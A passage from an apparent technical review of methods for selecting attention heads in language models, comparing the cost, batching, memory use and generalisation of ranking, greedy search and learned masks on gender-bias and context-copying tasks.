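| Qwen3-1.7B | 448 | 13.01 | not run | 29.36 | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 10.31 | not run | 20.71 | 1.90 |
| GPT2-large | 720 | 9.46 | not run | 13.43 | 2.43 |
| GPT2-xl | 1,200 | 29.38 | not run | 24.83 | 3.45 |

PGB-CT, the gradient-trained mask, is slower than ranking in GPT2-small but faster in GPT2-medium. In GPT2-xl, it takes about an eighth as long as ranking. On the 160 sentences of WinoBias, the methods take 2.1 to 3.4 times as long as on WinoGender. Their order from fastest to slowest stays the same, except that ranking is slightly faster than random sampling in GPT2-xl.

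### Do the times match the run counts?

In GPT2-medium, ranking tests 384 heads in 2.76 minutes, or 0.43 seconds per interventional run. Random sampling also takes 0.43 seconds per run, and greedy search takes 0.45 seconds per run over 47,355 runs. Because a run takes nearly the same time in all three methods, the number of runs is a good predictor of running time.

Based on the run counts, selecting 40% of the heads by greedy search should take 46.5 times as long as ranking in GPT2-small and 123 times as long in GPT2-medium. The measured ratios are close to these, at 46 and 129 on WinoGender and 46 and 122 on WinoBias.

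GPT2-xl on WinoBias fits less well, because a run takes 3.1 seconds in ranking but 3.9 seconds in random sampling, although a run does the same work in both. Yan and colleagues give a single time for each method with no measure of variation, so a difference of about 20% between two methods is weak evidence that one is faster.

The match also shows that the reported time for random sampling covers only one budget. Sampling at all four budgets takes 4,000 runs, and if the reported time covered them all, each run would be four times as fast as a run in ranking. The four random results for GPT2-medium therefore took about 29 minutes in total, whereas one ranking or one greedy search gives results for all four budgets.

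### How long would greedy search take on the larger models?

Multiplying the number of greedy runs by the time per run in ranking gives an estimate for the models on which greedy search is missing:

| Model | 10 heads, WinoGender | 40% of heads, WinoGender | 40% of heads, WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7 hours | 28 hours | 3.0 days |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.1 hours | 31 hours | 3.2 days |
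| GPT2-large | 1.6 hours | 36 hours | 4.2 days |
| GPT2-xl | 4.9 hours | 7.8 days | 16.8 days |

Yan and colleagues left out results that took more than two days to compute. By these estimates, greedy search on WinoGender would have finished within that limit for three of the four models. The result for Llama-3.2-1B would have been especially useful, because ranking and PGB-CT differ most on that model and greedy search could have shown whether either was close to the best set.

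Greedy search would take an afternoon to select ten heads in GPT2-xl, since it needs 11,955 runs instead of 461,040. It is impractical in these models mainly for selecting hundreds of heads.

### Why PGB-CT overtakes ranking

Dividing PGB-CT's time by the time of one run in ranking expresses it in interventional runs:

| Model | PGB-CT in runs, WinoGender | PGB-CT in runs, WinoBias | Runs for ranking |
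|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 172 | 221 | 72 |
| GPT2-small | 228 | 252 | 144 |
| GPT2-medium | 217 | 250 | 384 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 111 | 132 | 448 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94 | 112 | 512 |
| GPT2-large | 185 | 224 | 720 |
| GPT2-xl | 141 | 216 | 1,200 |

Training a mask takes the equivalent of roughly 95 to 250 runs, however many heads the model has. Ranking takes one run per head. In the GPT-2 family, PGB-CT therefore becomes faster than ranking at around 220 to 250 heads, which is between GPT2-small and GPT2-medium.

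The number of epochs explains why PGB-CT's running time stays so flat. In each epoch, every sentence goes through a forward pass with mixed values and a backward pass, which together take about as much computation as three forward passes. The 15 epochs used for attention heads therefore take as much computation as at least 45 forward passes per sentence, plus the passes needed to produce the counterfactual values and measure the rounded set. The rest of the measured time is probably overhead from training on small batches.

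However, a larger model can need more epochs. Yan and colleagues used 1,000 epochs and a learning rate ten times smaller to select from the 1,600 heads and 40 multi-layer perceptron blocks of LLaMA-13B. If training ran to the end, it took at least 3,000 runs' worth of computation, while ranking all 1,640 components would have taken 1,640. They give no running time for this experiment. The computation PGB-CT needs depends on how long the mask takes to settle, and not directly on the number of heads.

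Chintam and colleagues describe their learned mask, DiffMask+, as more efficient than other causal methods. They trained it on GPT2-small for 200 epochs, which takes as much computation as 600 runs of the model if the unaltered and counterfactual passes are stored, or about 1,000 if each epoch repeats them. Ranking the model's 144 heads takes 144 runs, and a greedy search for ten heads takes 1,395. By this estimate, DiffMask+ needs four to seven times as much computation as the ranking they compared it with. They report no running times, and the clearest saving they claim is over automated circuit discovery, which tests connections instead of heads.

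### Is the 229-fold speed-up a fair comparison?

Yan and colleagues state in their introduction that PGB-CT is 229 times as fast as greedy search and 1.76 times as fast as ranking in GPT2-medium on WinoGender. Both figures follow from the measured times. But in its measured time, greedy search produced sets of every size up to 154 heads, while PGB-CT's time appears to cover only one mask.

The reported times probably also leave out the search for penalty weights. Yan and colleagues tried a grid of values for λ₁ and λ₂, which control the size of the set, but do not say whether they included this search in the times. Their experiments on neurons suggest they did not. On the Professions prompts they trained for 30 epochs, which should take at least 90 runs' worth of computation, and the reported times correspond to about 90 to 115 runs in every model. On CounterFact they trained for 15 epochs,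 or at least 45 runs' worth, but the times correspond to only about 32 to 37 runs, perhaps because training stopped early. Neither set of times is long enough for more than one full training run. They could cover several training runs only if most of those stopped after a few epochs.

The next table shows how much these choices matter in GPT2-medium. The first row is measured, and the others are calculated from greedy search's measured time per run. The last column assumes a grid of five values for each penalty weight, so training 25 masks at 1.56 minutes each takes 39 minutes.

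| Greedy search stops at | Runs | Minutes | Compared with one mask | Compared with 25 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154 heads (40%) | 47,355 | 357 | 229 times as long | 9 times as long |
| 38 heads (10%) | 13,889 | 105 | 67 times as long | 2.7 times as long |
| 10 heads | 3,795 | 29 | 18 times as long | 0.7 times as long |

For ten heads, greedy search would finish sooner than the grid, and it would not need any tuning.

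The grid also removes PGB-CT's speed advantage over ranking. Training 25 masks takes 14 times as long as ranking in GPT2-medium and about three times as long in GPT2-xl. The number of heads above which PGB-CT is faster rises from about 220–250 to between 2,400 and 6,300, which is more than any model in the timing table has.

The 25 masks in the grid will differ in size, so one grid can supply sets for several budgets. A single training run may be enough, because the set shrinks as the penalties rise and the researcher can record it after every epoch. Neither approach guarantees a set of exactly the desired size.

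Zheng and Shi rank the heads by their scores in one trained mask. This makes the mask as reusable as an ordinary ranking, but their top 20 heads were a poor choice for a small budget.

PGB-CT's speed advantage is much more secure for neurons than for heads. Ranking the 24,576 neurons of GPT2-medium took 17.4 hours, while PGB-CT took 0.07 hours, or about four minutes. Even 25 masks would take PGB-CT less than two hours. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of components, which matters far more for neurons because a model has many more of them than heads.

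### Faster baselines

Yan and colleagues did not time attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every single head using the equivalent of about four forward passes per prompt pair. At 1.47 seconds per run, this would take about six seconds for GPT2-xl on WinoGender, compared with 29 minutes for patching each head directly. Patching the 100 heads with the highest estimates would add two and a half minutes. The whole procedure would still take less time than PGB-CT, which takes 3.45 minutes, and would have no penalty weights to tune.

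They explain that these methods usually work on connections or on neurons at single positions, and would need substantial adaptation for their problem. But adapting them to whole heads takes little work, because PGB-CT already computes the necessary gradients. The main change would be to estimate the logarithm of the bias ratio instead of the ratio itself.

Faster scoring also shortens greedy search. Choosing ten heads from the 60 with the highest estimates takes 555 runs, or about 14 minutes in GPT2-xl instead of 4.9 hours. But this shortlist may leave out a head that matters only in combination with others.

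Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, goes further and moves the search out of the model. The aim is to shift an output, such as the gap between two answers, by a chosen amount on each prompt, by adding vectors to a few internal activations. The method, Driver-OMP, works as follows:

1. For every candidate and every prompt, use gradients to estimate how much adding the vector would change the output. Store the estimates in a matrix with one column per candidate.
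2. Find the column that best matches the change still needed across all prompts, and add that candidate to the set.
3. Refit the strengths of all the chosen candidates together, and subtract the change they are predicted to produce.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining change is small, progress stalls or the budget runs out.
5. Test the finished set in the real model.

Only steps 1 and 5 run the model, so the number of passes does not grow with the budget. Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary matrix calculations. The search can account for some redundancy, because a second candidate that affects the same prompts in the same way adds little. It cannot detect that two heads work only together, because it treats effects as additive until the final test.

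Li and colleagues point out that their experiments match the number of heads but not the computation used in the search, which can differ greatly between methods. BUC evaluates 702 sets of heads before choosing one, while ranking by attribution evaluates none. The extra computation raised the sum of removal and recovery by at most 0.078 out of a possible 2.

Much of BUC's computation was also unnecessary. For the three symbol orders that allow only one prompt per count, each batch contained 48 copies of the same prompt. Running one copy would have given the same information with 1/48 of the computation.

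### Larger models

Published timings for larger models are less detailed. Nam and colleagues say that causal head gating, which learns one gate per head, takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. They tested it on Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters.

That figure is for fitting the gates, and the full procedure takes three fits for each of ten random seeds, or 30 per model and task. If each fit took five minutes, all 30 would take two and a half hours. A researcher who only needs one working set of heads could stop after the first few fits.

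*A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* applies masks to still larger models. It selects exactly 32 heads in each of three models, the largest being Gemma-3-12B. Fixing the number of heads in advance avoids a search over penalty weights, so the total selection time is closer to the time needed for one mask.

Ranking time depends on the number of heads, which grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has about six and a half times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B but only twice as many heads (1,024 versus 512). Most of the extra time therefore comes from slower passes, which slow mask training just as much. If the mask needs the same number of epochs on both models, the ratio of ranking time to mask training time should about double.

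### Batching

The timed runs probably used the GPU inefficiently. Each layer of GPT2-xl has about four times as many weights as a layer of GPT2-small, yet PGB-CT's time per layer is only 9% higher. Similarly, ranking takes only 2.1 to 3 times as long on WinoBias as on WinoGender, although WinoBias has 3.6 times as many sentences. This is likely because each operation takes a fixed time to start, which dominates when the sentences are short and the batches small.

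A researcher can use this spare capacity to speed up ranking by testing several heads in one pass. They put ten copies of each sentence into a batch and overwrite a different head in each copy. For WinoGender, that makes 440 rows and cuts the number of passes to a tenth. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so batching saves less time once the GPU is fully occupied. The same approach works for greedy search and random sampling, because each row can have a different set of heads overwritten.

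Mask training would gain less from better batching, because all the rows in a batch share one mask and each update depends on the previous one. Larger batches would speed up an epoch but also reduce the number of updates in it. The crossover at 220 to 250 heads therefore applies to the code that Yan and colleagues timed, and better batching would probably move it towards larger models.

Ranking can also skip layers. Overwriting a head in layer 30 leaves layers 1 to 29 unchanged, so the experimenter can store their outputs from the clean run and start at layer 30. This nearly halves the average computation per head. It helps greedy search less, because every run has to start at the earliest layer that contains a selected head.

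On the gender-bias sentences, the intervention changes nothing before the pronoun. With any of the methods, the experimenter can therefore also save work by storing the keys and values of the earlier tokens once and recomputing only the pronoun and the continuation. This would save more computation on long prompts than on these short ones.

### Parallel runs

The runs in top-k ranking and random sampling are independent, so both methods are easy to split across GPUs. With eight GPUs, ranking GPT2-xl's heads on WinoGender would ideally take 3.7 minutes, about as long as PGB-CT takes on one.

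Greedy search can split only the runs within each step across GPUs. Eight GPUs would cut the 7.8 days for GPT2-xl to about one day at best, and each additional GPU would save less time.

Training a single mask is harder to split across GPUs. They can share the sentences in a batch, but WinoGender has only 44 sentences. Testing different penalty weights is easier to split, since each mask trains separately. Eight GPUs could train 25 masks for GPT2-xl in four rounds, which would take about 14 minutes.

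### Memory

Ranking, greedy search and random sampling need only enough memory to run the model and store the counterfactual values. An 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a 48-gigabyte A6000.

Training a mask takes more memory because of the backward pass, but far less than training the model. The weights stay frozen, so the Adam optimiser keeps its two extra numbers per trained value only for the mask. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, that is 2,048 numbers, compared with about 16 billion for training all the weights.

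If the intermediate values do not fit in memory, the researcher can store them for only some layers and recompute the others during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass to each update, so an update that took the equivalent of three forward passes takes about four. Smaller batches also save memory but increase the overhead per sentence. Memory also limits batched ranking, because each extra copy of a sentence takes up space.

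## Do the selected heads keep their effect on new inputs and tasks?

Yan and colleagues measured each set of heads on the same sentences they had used to choose it. This tends to overstate the set's effect, because part of the measured effect comes from quirks of those sentences. Explaining a behaviour or editing a model requires an effect that holds on other sentences, and often on other tasks.

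### Fitting the noise in a small dataset

In this invented example, 100 heads remain outside the set, and none of them would add anything on average across all possible sentences. Adding a head still shifts the effect on any one sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so averaging over 44 sentences leaves an error of about 0.003 in each head's measured gain. If the errors are independent, the head with the largest measured gain appears to add 0.0075 with 44 sentences and 0.004 with 160, but it adds nothing on average on new sentences.

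Every method that chooses heads by measured effects has this problem, but a longer search has more chances to fit noise. Ranking the heads in GPT2-small means measuring 144 effects once. A greedy search for 40% of the heads compares 6,699 sets, picking the best one at each step. PGB-CT, the gradient-trained mask, is fitted to the same sentences for up to 15 epochs, and the search for penalty weights gives it more chances to fit noise.

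Yan and colleagues describe no test on held-out sentences (ones not used to select the heads), and their main results table has no confidence intervals. In GPT2-small on WinoGender, with 40% of the heads selected, greedy search leads ranking by 0.006 and PGB-CT by 0.001. Without held-out results, we can't tell whether either lead would hold on new sentences. Large gaps, such as the one between ranking and random sampling in GPT2-xl, are safer to trust. There, the top-ranked 10% of heads have over three times the effect of the best of 1,000 random sets, even though picking the best random set also fits noise.

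Yan and colleagues used only the development split of WinoBias, citing a remark by Vig and colleagues about its stability. They could easily have run a held-out test on the test split, which has 130 usable sentences. Measuring all 96 sets in their WinoBias results on that split would take one interventional run per set, or roughly three minutes in total at the speeds they report.

WinoGender has no spare sentences, so a researcher would need to cross-validate by choosing heads on 40 sentences, measuring their effect on the other four, and repeating until every sentence has been used as a test. This requires eleven searches, which would take about two and a half days in total if each were a greedy search up to 40% of the heads in GPT2-medium.

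Confidence intervals alone would not remove the bias, because all 44 sentences were used to choose the set of heads. Resampling the sentences shows only how much a fixed set's effect depends on particular ones.

Other researchers did separate selection from evaluation. Basile and colleagues chose heads for country names on training questions and tested them on different questions. For toxic language, they held out some toxic words, and reversing the selected heads made the model use those words less often too. Li and colleagues used separate batches for selection and evaluation, but the prompts in the two batches differ only in their random symbol order.

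### Different sets with similar effects

The *Jaccard similarity* of two sets of heads is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no heads in common. Yan and colleagues report that, for GPT2-small on WinoBias, PGB-CT's set has a similarity of 0.64 with greedy search's set and 0.44 with the top-ranked set.

These figures appear to refer to sets of 20% of the heads, or about 28. At that size, PGB-CT shares about 22 heads with greedy search and 17 with ranking, while two random sets would share about five. The paper also states that the PGB-CT and greedy sets differ in only three components. That doesn't fit these figures, because two sets of 28 heads with 25 in common would have a similarity of 0.81.

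The selected sets differ much more than their effects, which are 0.116 for greedy search, 0.115 for PGB-CT and 0.111 for ranking. This is mostly because one head, which all three methods pick when the budget is one, has an effect of 0.105 alone. The other 27 heads together add only about 0.01, so swapping several of them barely changes the total. Redundancy between heads can also make different sets have similar effects.

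Two sets can have similar effects even with no heads in common. Li and colleagues selected a single head for prompts with all the Bs first, and it is not among the twelve they selected for prompts with all the Cs first. Yet on the Bs-first prompts, those twelve heads have a recovery of 0.958, compared with 0.974 for the single head. Heads outside a selected set may therefore be able to produce the same effect.

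The selection also varies between runs when the prompts vary. For the random symbol order, Li and colleagues list the heads from three runs, which selected eight, seven and six. Five heads appear in all three sets, and the similarity between pairs of sets ranges from 0.56 to 0.86. In the other orders, every run selected the same heads but also used the same prompts.

### New counts, orders and answer words

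Li and colleagues found the heads by comparing 50 Bs with 150, then tested the same heads on three new pairs of counts: 0 and 150, 25 and 175, and 75 and 125.

| Order of the symbols | Removal: original counts / new counts | Recovery: original counts / new counts |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.906 / 0.832 | 0.974 / 0.874 |
| All Cs first | 0.655 / 0.612 | 0.759 / 0.689 |
| Alternating | 0.916 / 0.839 | 0.914 / 0.855 |
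| Random | 0.866 / 0.786 | 0.823 / 0.811 |

Most of the effect carries over, with losses of at most 0.10. But this is a mild test, because the prompts keep the same template, symbols and order, and one of the new pairs reuses the count of 150. The new figures are also averages over three pairs, which could hide a weak result on one of them.

Changing the order of the symbols matters far more. The single head selected for the Bs-first order has a recovery of only 0.129 on the Cs-first prompts, although comparing one head with twelve is unfair. In separate experiments, Li and colleagues used eight heads in every set, and recovery ranged from −0.84 to +0.89 when they tested sets on orders other than their own.

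A recovery of zero means that copying brings the output no closer to its target. For one direction of copying, a recovery of −0.84 means that the output either moved the wrong way by 0.84 times the count effect or passed the target by 1.84 times the count effect. So heads that work well for one order can make the result for another order worse than no intervention. The sets kept more of their effect when the final part of the prompt was reworded, with removal between 0.64 and 0.93 and recovery between 0.70 and 0.96.

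The choice of answer words matters too. The original search used "various" and "successful". The table compares the heads it found with heads from a new search for each pair of answers.

| Answer words | Original heads: removal / recovery | New search: removal / recovery | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 0.772 / 0.810 | 0.812 / 0.846 | 0.61 |
| A, B | 0.704 / 0.741 | 0.861 / 0.884 | 0.39 |
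| cat, dog | 0.382 / 0.431 | 0.642 / 0.701 | 0.24 |

When the answer words are yes and no, the original heads do almost as well as those found by a new search. With cat and dog, they lose about 40% of both scores. In a wider scan of 256 answer pairs in each of the four orders, the fixed sets reached a removal of 0.85 and a recovery of 0.70 in only 6% of cases. These thresholds are strict, though, since the heads for the Cs-first order miss the removal threshold even with the original answer words.

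### From symbols to sentences

Li and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen on strings of symbols matter for ordinary sentences. Each prompt contains 16 reports about two mutually exclusive states. For example, "the item is open" and "the item is not closed" support the same state. The model answers yes or no when asked whether one state has more supporting reports than the other. Each state word appears eight times, so the model cannot get the answer by counting them.

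Pythia-410M answers correctly 77.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows how much zeroing eight heads lowers accuracy.

| How the eight heads were chosen | Drop in accuracy | Share of the lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Search on sentences | 15.2 points | 56% |
| Search on symbols, with yes and no as answers | 8.2 points | 30% |
| At random from the same layers | 0.8 points | 3% |

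The heads from the symbol search have about half the effect of heads chosen for the task, and ten times the effect of random heads. The symbol search used no sentences, so the effect of its heads cannot come from fitting noise in the sentences.

But both tasks have yes-or-no answers. The heads may help produce that answer rather than weigh the reports, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two explanations with their tests. A researcher could zero the same heads on yes-or-no questions that involve no counting. A similar drop in accuracy would suggest that the heads mainly help produce the answer.

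In a later version with more topics, the drop was 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. The result holds in more than one model, but each figure comes from a single selection run and has no confidence interval.

### Heads found for one relation and tested on another

Zheng and Shi zero heads to stop a model from repeating irrelevant context. They studied transfer between 19 relations, such as country to capital or object to material, which they grouped into four families. Niu and colleagues (2025) had earlier argued that the heads behind this repetition are largely specific to each relation.

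Zheng and Shi selected 80 heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B for each relation and zeroed each set on prompts for every relation. They measured how much this widened the margin between the right answer and the distracting one.

| Relation in the test prompts | Average gain in the margin |
|---|---|
| The one used for selection | 4.72 |
| Another in the same family | 3.16 |
| One in a different family | 2.80 |

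Heads chosen for an unrelated relation keep 59% of the effect, so they are far from specific to one relation. Choosing heads for a relation in the same family only slightly raises recovery, the share of the lost margin that the intervention restores, by 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.24).

The transfer probably comes from heads that many of the searches select. When Zheng and Shi searched on a mixture of all the relations, the resulting 80 heads shared an average of 33 with each single-relation set, compared with about six expected by chance. They also note that 75 of the 80 appear in at least one single-relation set, but this is weaker evidence because about 63 would appear in one if all 19 searches had picked heads at random.

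New wording also weakens the effect. When Zheng and Shi tested heads on a different template for the same relations, recovery fell by 11% to 14% in three of the four families. It fell by 44% in the fourth, which covers statements such as "The sparrow is a kind of bird".

They also tried copying the heads' outputs from a prompt without the distraction instead of zeroing them. For the 80 heads from the mixed search, zeroing restored 146% of the lost margin and copying restored 60%. Part of the difference may arise because zeroing covers every position in the prompt and copying covers only the last. Copying restored only 6.5% for heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected, so the choice of heads still matters under the new intervention.

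### Harm to ordinary prompts

Intervening on a set of heads can suppress unwanted copying but also damage answers that were already correct. Zheng and Shi tested for this damage on relations from another collection, using prompts with no distracting context. They counted how often the right answer was among the model's three most likely tokens.

| Heads zeroed | Right answer in the top three |
|---|---|
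| None | 82.9% |
| From the mixed search | 84.1% |
| From searches on one family (average) | 82.2% |
| From searches on one relation (average) | 78.5% |
| From the search on countries and capitals | 72.3% |

Accuracy on some relations fell far more than the average shows. Zeroing the country–capital heads cut accuracy on naming a star's constellation from 85.6% to 41.7%, while zeroing the heads from the mixed search raised it to 87.8%. Across all relations, the right answer usually remained among the ten most likely tokens, and zeroing the country–capital heads lowered this top-ten accuracy only from 92.9% to 90.9%.

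Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall facts of that kind, whereas a mixed search selects a head only if it reduces copying across many relations. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that selecting heads on varied prompts is an easy precaution even when only one kind of prompt matters.

Intervening on the heads from the mixed search also does some harm. On 272 prompts that require the model to use information from the context, the share with the right answer in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%, though the share with it in first place stayed at 31.6%. The largest loss was in tasks where the prompt pairs words with made-up labels. Those tasks depend on copying from the context, which the intervention suppresses.

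### Does selection help later editing?

Chintam and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning selected parts of GPT2-small to reduce gender bias. They chose ten heads by ranking heads on their individual effects and ten with DiffMask+, their learned mask. They also selected heads with automated circuit discovery (ACDC). All three methods selected the same five heads, far more overlap than expected by chance.

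Most of these heads are in the last few layers, whereas Vig and colleagues found heads in the middle layers of the same model. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the prompts explain the difference. They used sentences such as "The nurse said that", while the earlier work on heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. If the prompts are the reason, heads chosen for "gender bias" on one dataset may be the wrong ones to edit for another, even within one model.

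They then trained only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table gives three bias scores. Each is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 means no overall preference. *Perplexity* measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Parts trained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
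|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Last four attention layers | 26.7 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Ten heads from ranking | 27.6 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 27.8 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Selection helped on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs about many kinds of gender stereotype. The selected heads lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.03, while random heads left it unchanged. On WinoBias, random heads did at least as well as the selected ones, and training the last four attention layers or the whole model worked better than either. The Professions score is a weaker test because the prompts used to select the heads came from the same dataset.

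Training ten selected heads harmed the model's general ability about as much as training ten random heads. Both raised perplexity by about 17% and lowered accuracy on a grammar benchmark from 0.80 to 0.77 or 0.78. Training the whole model did far more damage. Training the four attention layers, which contain 48 heads, raised perplexity slightly less than training ten heads did.

The results for the ACDC heads and the heads chosen by ranking are identical. Either both methods led to the same fine-tuned heads or one row was copied by mistake, so the ACDC results provide no independent support.

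In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on using localization to choose where to intervene. They studied edits to a model's factual knowledge in whole layers, not heads. According to Chintam and colleagues, edits could succeed, but the locations identified by causal tracing did not predict which edits would. One possible reason is that an edit can leave the stored fact unchanged and override it later, on its way to the output.

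More recent work cited by Yan and colleagues is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that editing guided by tracing can rival fine-tuning, and Prakash and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning improves performance by strengthening circuits that a model already has. Neither finding settles whether selection helps, because an edit that succeeds in a traced location can work just as well elsewhere. To find out, a researcher has to apply the same edit to other sets of the same size and compare both the intended change and the damage.

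Another option is to choose the heads by the results of the edit itself, as the jailbreak defence AttentionSwitch does.
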